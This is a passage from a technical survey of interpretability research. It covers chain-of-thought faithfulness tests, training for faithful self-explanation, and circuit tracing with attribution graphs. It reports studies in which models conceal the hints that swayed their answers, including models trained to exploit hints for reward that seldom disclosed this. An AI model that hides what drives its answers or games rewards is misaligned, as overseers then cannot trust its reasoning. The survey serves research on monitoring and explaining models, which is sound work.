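Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by adding a feature to the prompt that pushes it towards a particular answer, then checking whether its reasoning mentions that feature. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this with a set of difficult reasoning tasks in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One such feature was a set of worked examples in which the same option was always correct. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the feature. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which criticizes how people use this result, explains the logic of the design. If the feature changes the answer across similar cases while the chains of thought stay roughly the same in the relevant respect, the answer cannot depend on the chain alone.

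Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a version of the test with four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which it does.

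The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study at Anthropic by Chen, Benton and colleagues. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates of acknowledgement only modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they disclosed this in their chains less than 2% of the time.

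Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the number of parameters a model uses per token explained little of the difference.

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition matters a lot. Young also scored the same chains with a keyword search, followed by a vote of three other models on the unclear cases.

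| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

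The professor hint moves from second-lowest to highest. The keyword search counted any chain of thought that mentioned the professor's opinion, while Claude judged whether the chain relied on it. A model can easily mention the professor and then present its answer as the result of its own analysis.

Users who read only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, although a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

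### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text about billions of calculations must leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding that at least 80% of the chains failed the hint test. They then replaced each failed chain with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one, 60% of the time, so those chains had affected the answer even though they never mentioned the hint.

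They also showed that a hint can influence the answer through a chain of thought that doesn't mention it. If the professor's opinion leads the model to write an argument for C, and that argument leads it to answer C, the argument is part of the cause. Whether such a chain is faithful depends partly on how faithfulness is defined. Either way, the omission is serious for a clinician who wants to know whether a colleague's remark in the notes swayed the model.

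Another of their experiments is less convincing. They generated many chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For the professor hint and Google's Gemma 3 4B, this was close to 0.9 at k = 16, which they take as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if each chain independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability would still be about 0.89 (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a user normally sees only one chain. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, generating more chains made little difference.

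Another limitation of the hint test is that it works only when hints change models' answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that capable models increasingly resist hints, which leaves the test with little to measure. But Young's 12 models still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs.

### Changing the facts

A self-explanation usually implies something about how the model would answer in other cases. If a model attributes a patient's low risk of heart disease to age, then raising the age in the patient's notes should raise the model's estimate of the risk, and anyone can make that edit and check.

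*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has the model itself edit the input in a way it predicts will change its answer, then runs the model on the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But a success shows only that the edit is enough to change the answer. Adding "crushing chest pain" to a patient's notes would probably change most models' estimates, whatever the original estimate depended on.

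Mayne and colleagues ask whether explanations help an observer predict the model's behaviour. Their test begins with a real record, such as a man in his forties with normal cholesterol and flat ST segments on his ECG, and the model's yes-or-no answer about heart disease. An observer, which is another language model, has to predict the answer for a second real patient who differs in at most two respects. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

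gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%. The results were similar when the observer read the chain of thought instead of the explanation meant for the user. The average gain was highest on a diabetes dataset, at 43%, and lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6%.

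However, between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle against active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men despite that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The rate was around 7% for the leading models, and GPT-5.2 did no better than Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, so a user of a strong model still cannot tell which explanations are highly misleading.

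To test whether a model's explanations draw on information about itself that other models lack, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The drop is some evidence of self-knowledge, but its small size means that most of the benefit came from information another model could supply, presumably by inferring a sensible reason for the answer.

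An explanation that predicts well may still be unfaithful. For example, Claude's schoolbook account of adding 36 and 59 would correctly predict its answers to other sums, even though it doesn't describe how Claude computes them.

Some causes are hard to guess from the text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that picks a random whole number. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11, but the model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses when the function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b". An investigation of this kind costs one or two dollars, and the result is based on measured behaviour,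 not the model's own explanation.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

The tests described so far change the prompt. Researchers can also change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain off after every sentence and asked for an answer at that point. In a separate test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

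The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest science questions, the model scored 96% with or without a chain, while on algebra the chain raised its score from 28% to 43%. Using rows of dots in place of the chain did not raise the score, so the benefit did not come merely from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the chain made little difference, which suggests that its exact wording did not carry hidden information.

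If a model gives the same answer without its chain of thought, it did not need the chain to reach that answer. As Lanham and colleagues point out, the chain could still be accurate, just as a person who knows an answer at once may give correct reasons for it afterwards.

More recent work has found a flaw in some of these tests. Chains often end with a sentence such as "the answer is C", which the model may just copy. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) explains that corrupting this sentence will change the answer, and that an experimenter may then wrongly conclude that the earlier reasoning, or its absence, was decisive.

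The long chains of current reasoning models also contain stretches that have little or no effect on the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each chain after which the remaining text could be cut without changing the answer. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, damage to the text before that point was much more harmful than damage after it. The later text often included passages in which the model seemed to challenge or recheck its answer. These passages had little or no influence on the result, although a reader would naturally take them as a sign of care.

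### When the task needs the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their chains of thought for most of the tasks tested. This would make the reasoning of future models harder to read, but it may only reflect that the questions were easier for larger models. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) used a task that models cannot do without writing out intermediate steps. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through a series of swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each swap.

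Suppose the boxes start as A B C D and the model is told to swap boxes 1 and 2, then boxes 3 and 4. The correct states after the two swaps are B A C D and then B A D C. Xin replaces the first written state with a wrong one, such as C A B D, and lets the model continue. A model that works from its own text will write C A D B, while one that has tracked the letters internally can still write B A D C. The edit comes before any final answer appears, so the model has none to copy.

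The smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) followed the altered step 16% to 18% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter models followed it 97% to 100% of the time. Much of the difference arose because small models often lost track of the letters anyway, but reliance on the written steps still rose with size on problems where the model's own steps had been correct. Without written steps, the models that could do the task at all averaged 4.1% accuracy on problems with four or more swaps, about the same as the 4.2% expected from guessing among the 24 possible arrangements.

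METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), using larger models and a harder version of the hint test. It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten, and included a clue to the answer. A correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues were simple, like those in Anthropic's study, while others took work to decipher. For example, one gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

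METR reproduced Anthropic's low rates of Claude 3.7 mentioning the original simple hints. It also examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without writing out the steps, and found three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue. METR then had OpenAI's o3 read the chains without seeing the clues, and o3 identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that did not.

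These results support reading chains of thought to check whether a model carried out a long computation, since the steps have to appear somewhere. They are weaker evidence that a chain shows where its premises came from. METR counted a chain as faithful if it showed every major step, even if it attributed the numbers to a dream. When METR asked only whether the chain mentioned the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The prompts also pressed the models to use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise tended to ignore them.

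The results also offer little assurance about influences simple enough to affect a model's answer without written reasoning, such as deference to a professor or too much weight on a patient's sex. Many of the influences that a patient or a court would want to know about are of this kind.

### Training models to explain themselves

Developers could try to train models to give faithful explanations, but they have no correct explanations to use as training examples. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the right explanation depends on how the model makes its decisions, which can change during training. So researchers instead reward models for passing one of the tests.

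In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for chains of thought that let a second model predict its answers correctly. Their method runs the first model on a question with and without a planted cue. The second model reads the chain and predicts what the first would answer without the cue. Chains that lead to a correct prediction become good examples, and the first model rewrites the others to state the cue's influence. Training then makes the good chains more likely and the bad ones less likely. The model cannot succeed by always saying that the cue influenced its answer, because the score also penalises saying so falsely.

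With gpt-oss-120b, the training improved the detection of cues by 35 points, but it improved predictions on more general variations of a question by only 2 points. The training also did not carry over from cues that recommend an answer to cues that advise against one. The model seems to have learned to report a certain kind of influence, but much less about how to explain its answers in general.

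Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a wider range of behaviour, drawn from investigations like the one into the random-number function. The models learned to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit to the prompt would change what they had done. This ability did carry over to a different source of conversations and to planted hints that the training had not included. The researchers also trained models to write full explanations. These helped weak observers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

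They also checked whether the successful models had learned to introspect. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on data about its own behaviour and on data about the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This suggests that training can improve a model's statements about itself by teaching it facts about its behaviour that any observer could learn. The result does not quite contradict the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, since they tested models without such training.

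Another approach compares the prompt words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* uses an attribution method such as LIME to rank the words for each, then measures how similar the two rankings are. Llama 3.1 8B wrote five explanations for each of its answers to a set of common-sense questions. The average rank correlation was 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.32 for the best. The researchers then trained models to prefer the best explanations over the worst. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions but not to other attribution methods, so the models had learned to satisfy a particular way of scoring words.

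A badly chosen reward can make the reasoning worse. *CRoS* (2026) examined training that rewards a model when cutting its chain of reasoning changes the answer. This is meant to make the answer depend on the chain, but a model can also get the reward by writing chains with so little useful content that its answers become unstable. Under two such rewards, 27% and 30% of the chains explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% for the paper's own method, which scrambles the chain instead. Rewarding sensitivity to inserted mistakes also had a drawback, since it taught models not to correct themselves.

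Ordinary training can also create the problem. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model practised arithmetic with hints that were usually right and was rewarded for correct answers. It learned to follow the hints, including the wrong ones, and seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training made it disclose the hints much more often, and one also made it less likely to follow a wrong hint.

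### Checking the words against the computation

In all of these tests, researchers infer what happened inside a model from its behaviour. They can also trace part of the internal computation and compare it with the stated reasons. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites cases in which Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model had made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, though nothing in the text showed this. But *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that such tracing is laborious and covers one example at a time.

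Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to automate the comparison between a model's chain of thought and its computation. For each sentence of the chain, their method picks out a few informative tokens and traces only the computation around them. It then builds two graphs of how the sentences relate, one from the traced computation and one from the model's representations of the sentences. The method treats a greater distance between the graphs as stronger evidence that the chain is unfaithful. It outperformed existing detectors on four datasets. However, the labels in those datasets come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, so agreement with them does not show that the method has found the true computation.

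Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a model's activations help explain its ordinary behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change what another model did, first from the conversation alone and then with one of three such tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but hardly ever connected the two. For one of the tools, the output contained an explicit statement of the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The comparison covered only tools that read activations, not methods that change them.

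## Local explanation by tracing the internal computation

Researchers who trace a model's internal computation often present the result as an attribution graph, a diagram of how internal features influenced one another and one token of the output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the current form of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and several other groups have since reproduced it on small open models.

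### Why single neurons are hard to read

A typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, so knowing that it is active reveals little. This makes it hard to explain a computation by following it from neuron to neuron. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) say in *circuit-tracer* that this sharing of neurons, which researchers call superposition, probably happens because models have to represent many more concepts than they have neurons.

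For example, a network can represent three concepts with two neurons by using the activations (1, 0) for fever, (−0.5, 0.87) for chest pain and (−0.5, −0.87) for a fracture, which are three directions spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them, so neither has a clear meaning on its own, but each direction stands for one concept. Multiplying the first activation by 1 and the second by 0, then adding the results, tests for fever. The sum is 1 if only fever is present and −0.5 if only one of the other two is. The scheme fails if all three are present, because their activations cancel out, but most texts involve only a tiny fraction of the concepts a model can represent.

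A sparse dictionary is an additional network that tries to recover such directions. It turns a list of activations h into a much longer list z, then uses z to rebuild the original:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function f sets negative values, and in some versions small positive ones, to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that ĥ is close to h while only a few entries of z are above zero at a time. Each entry of z is an internal feature, and z is often at least 32 times as long as h. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts in which it is most active and the output tokens it makes more likely.

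This kind of dictionary, a sparse autoencoder, shows which concepts are active but not how the model computes one from another. To trace the computation, researchers use a transcoder, which has the same form but imitates one step of the model, the feed-forward layer, by predicting the layer's output from its input. The feed-forward layer follows attention and transforms each position's list separately.

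### A more readable substitute

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate their method with an 18-layer research model. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model presumably has to construct the abbreviation from the name.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the activations at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer l is

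ŷ(l) = W(1→l) a(1) + W(2→l) a(2) + … + W(l→l) a(l)

where a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and W(k→l) holds the weights connecting them to layer l. Letting features skip layers makes the graphs simpler, because models often strengthen the same piece of information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. The drawback is that the simpler path may not match what the model does. In this example, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph hides.

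The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 on average were active per token. Substituting it for all the feed-forward layers produces a replacement model, a more readable network trained to imitate parts of the original. The researchers tested it on varied prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, and it predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. This selection left out the easiest cases, but a replacement that fails to match the original on half of these prompts still needs a correction before anyone can use it to explain a particular answer.

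### Matching the model on one prompt

The correction produces what Ameisen and colleagues call a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the correction adds the transcoder's error back to its predictions. If the original layer produces 5.0 at some point and the transcoder predicts 4.4, the researchers add a constant error term of 0.6. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors used to rescale activations at the values the original model computed for this prompt. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original, although it may compute that output differently.

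Freezing these parts also simplifies the arithmetic. The input to each feature becomes a sum of separate contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error terms. The contribution of a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source s, and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to the target t, including those through frozen attention. These contributions are the edges of the graph.

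Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a target feature that promotes D as the next letter of an abbreviation. It contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the target's input. If another feature contributes 0.4 and an error term contributes −0.2, the total input is 1.7. If this exceeds the target's threshold, the target activates at 1.7 and contributes to later features.

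### Pruning and labelling

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software has to find the important ones. It ignores the signs of the edges and converts the inputs to each node into shares that add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If "Digital" supplies 60% of the input to a feature for D, and that feature supplies 50% of the input to "DAG", the path has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If N is the table of all the shares, adding up paths of every length gives

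B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. B contains the total influence of every node on every other. By default, the software keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Pruning makes a graph easier to read but leaves more of the computation unexplained. One measure of this is the completeness score, the share of the nodes' input that does not come from error terms, with more influential nodes counting for more. Deleted nodes count as errors. These are the results for another invented organisation, the International Advanced Security Group:

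| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that the graph traces all the way back to the prompt. On a sample prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Replacement scores are lower because untraced influence adds up with each step along a path. If every node received 80% of its input from known sources, a two-step path would retain 64% of the influence and a four-step path 41%.

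The last step before testing is to label the features and group those with the same role. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the initial D matters here, so the researchers treat the three as one. In the simplified graph, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activates features that promote its first letter in the right position. These lead to features for "DA" and "DAG", which make the output more likely. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an abbreviation and that the N is already there. The word "National" has little influence, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects attention, which the graph does not explain.

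### Testing the graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, the researchers change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. For example, reversing the sign of the "Digital" features weakened the features for an initial D and for "DA". Reversing the "Analytics" features also weakened the "DA" features, as the graph predicts.

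They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, removing each feature in each graph in turn and measuring how later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72.

Some of this agreement comes from how the tests work. The researchers keep attention frozen during the tests too, so a direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to appear. It is more informative to check whether the indirect effects also appear. For the case studies, the researchers usually tried intervening at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also often had to push features to negative values to change the output noticeably, they suspect because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

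Researchers also made the same changes in both the local replacement model and the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but diverged considerably over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy about which broad groups of features matter than about the exact steps of a long computation.

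### A step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer

A successful graph can reveal intermediate steps that word scores cannot. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Word scores might show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered. The graph also showed that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" operated at the same time.

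To test whether the Texas step mattered, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced California's capital.

Such clear results are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This success rate is a serious limitation for a clinician who needs an explanation of a particular answer and cannot switch to a prompt that is easier to trace.

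### Why a graph holds for one prompt

Each graph is local because its error terms and attention weights are fixed at their values for one prompt, so it is guaranteed to match the original model exactly only on that prompt. For example, in the layer where the error term was 0.6, the original might produce 3.0 on another prompt and the transcoder 3.5. The correct error term would then be −0.5, and keeping the old one would give 4.1 instead of 3.0. The attention weights also change between prompts, which changes how information moves between positions.

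Even if someone only changes "no chest pain" to "chest pain" in a patient's notes, the graph of the original answer does not reliably predict the new answer, and explaining that answer requires a new graph.

In a 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Graphs of the same task instead show what look like entries in a lookup table, such as a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Each graph may be a fair account of one sum but miss the structure that all the sums share.

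Combining graphs from several prompts is also difficult because the features may differ. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. The transcoder had split what seems to be a single function into narrower features that each cover only some contexts. The transcoder's features also have connections whose weights are the same for every prompt, but the researchers found most of these hard to interpret.

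### What the graphs miss

Freezing attention can leave the most important part of the computation out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model chose B. The graph traces this choice to an active feature for tokens following "(b)", which does not explain how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and showed by intervention that these were crucial. They suspect that the model's attention picks out the marked option, a step the graph omits because attention is frozen. The same problem would affect a multiple-choice question about a diagnosis.

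Error terms can hide the computation too. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs in the graph, so the trace stops there. In one example, the model refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for a malicious program. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder probably worked poorly because the text was so unlike its training data. Failures on unusual inputs matter more than the same number on ordinary text, because unusual inputs are often the ones people most want explained.

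Another weakness is that a graph includes only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. Explaining why the model invents a fact requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up person, Michael Batkin. Without a suitable comparison, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features. A clinician who asks why a model didn't mention a dangerous diagnosis faces a similar problem, because the relevant features may never have become active.

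Finally, the labels may be wrong or too coarse. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they first labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the mistake because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so they could check the feature on all of them. The same check is impossible for a "heart disease" feature, because nobody can list every text that should activate it. A reader who sees only the finished diagram may find it more convincing than the evidence for its labels justifies.

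### Adding attention and using neurons again

Researchers have since tried to add the missing explanation of attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, and adds this information to the graphs. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has trained replacements for both the attention and feed-forward layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* shows the resulting graphs, which list the pairs of features that cause the model to attend from one position to another. These additions address the gap in the multiple-choice example, but they also give researchers more nodes and connections to interpret.

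*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether transcoders are necessary, by tracing computations through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the output of the feed-forward layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100, and a better way of calculating their importance closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. On simple grammar tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The parents", about 200 neurons almost fully accounted for the model's preference for the correct verb. Because these neurons are part of the model itself, the method does not need error terms to make up for an imperfect substitute.

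This is some evidence that networks are less tangled than researchers had thought. But a small set of neurons may still be hard to interpret, and choosing between "is" and "are" is a narrow test. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoder features clearly better than neurons on their own measures, which included how easily a language model could interpret them. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they do not settle which units best explain an ordinary answer.

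### Automatic labels and larger models

Labelling a graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini instead. The model describes each feature from five texts in which it is active, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one.

The researchers tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions like the one about Dallas. It found the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the method failed to group them, and in the third the graph contained none. Strengthening the groups it found made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

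These questions had a known structure, so the researchers could tell what a good graph should contain. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show how the model was calculating. In a more open-ended search, the researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages and had another model choose the most interesting ones. They reviewed ten and presented two. In one, the text said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river.

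*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process for Llama 3.1 8B, using neurons instead of transcoder features. It groups neurons by which words of the prompt activate them and which outputs they promote. One language model describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's measured effects from the description alone. Across eight groups from the Dallas example, the automatic descriptions of what activated a group scored about the same as a human expert's, with an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78. The automatic descriptions of a group's effects on the output scored higher than the expert's, at 0.81 against 0.65.

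They then tested the groups on the model itself, which originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. So the label roughly described what the neurons did, although the model could still answer correctly without them.

The models in these studies are small by current standards. Hanna and colleagues' software can trace models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, but human experts worked out the final diagram. When a commercial model's weights are secret, only the company that owns it can build the graphs.

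Each graph explains one token, so a 300-token answer would need 300 graphs. Labelling them by hand, at one to two hours each, would take 300 to 600 hours. At Patel and colleagues' prices, labelling them would cost $15 to $180, and probably more for a long medical record, because the number of active features grows with prompt length. Someone would still have to work out which graphs contain the step that decided the answer.

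## Attempts at a global explanation of a large model

An attribution graph explains one token of one answer, so even a large collection of graphs reveals little about prompts outside the collection. A reasonable standard for a global explanation is that it lets people predict how the model will behave on inputs nobody has examined, including unusual ones. The rule for the hospital alarm meets this standard, because a clinician who knows it can work out what the monitor will do for any future patient. Nobody has such an explanation for a large language model. Some attempts cover a whole model in little detail, while others explain a small part of one well.

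### Averaging local explanations

The easiest approach is to compute word scores for many inputs and average them, but this can fail even when every score is correct. Suppose a hospital runs the heart-attack model on the notes of 34 patients and measures the effect of "chest pain" by deleting it. In 25 patients' notes, the phrase appears as part of "no chest pain" and lowers the estimated risk by 0.18. In the other nine, it appears without the "no" and raises the risk by 0.50. The effects add up to −4.50 and +4.50, so the average is zero. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the phrase has no effect, although it changed the estimate for every patient.

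Averaging the sizes of the effects and ignoring their signs gives about 0.26, which indicates that the phrase matters but not in which direction. The average also depends on who the patients are. With 20 patients of each kind, it would be +0.16 for the same model. An average therefore describes a model on a particular sample and may not hold at the next hospital. The 2026 study of SHAP's causal faithfulness found a similar problem in practice, since averaging removed the information in single scores about the direction of an effect.

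### Fitting a readable surrogate

Another approach is to fit a surrogate, either a decision tree or a short list of rules, to the model's outputs and read that instead. Success is usually measured by how often the surrogate and the model agree, but a surrogate with high agreement can still be wrong about an important group of cases. For the hospital alarm, the surrogate "sound the alarm if the culture is positive" is right for seven of the eight combinations of signs and wrong only for patients with fever and low blood pressure but no positive culture. If one patient in 100 is like this, the surrogate agrees with the monitor 99% of the time, but anyone who relies on it will be wrong about all of these patients.

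A more detailed tree would fix the alarm example. Language models are harder because someone has to choose a fixed list of inputs for the tree, such as the patient's age or whether a certain word is present, and the tree cannot show the influence of anything left off that list. A tree also picks from a few possible outputs, while a chatbot writes text. Simple surrogates are therefore best suited to narrow questions, such as whether a model will refuse a request.

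A replacement model built from transcoders is a far more detailed surrogate and learns its own features, but it has the same weakness on unfamiliar inputs. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder that perfectly imitated the original on its training texts might have learned a different function, and could be very inaccurate on different kinds of text.

### Probing for what a model represents

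A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property of the input from the model's activations. To build one for a patient's sex, researchers run the model on notes about men and women, record the activations h, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

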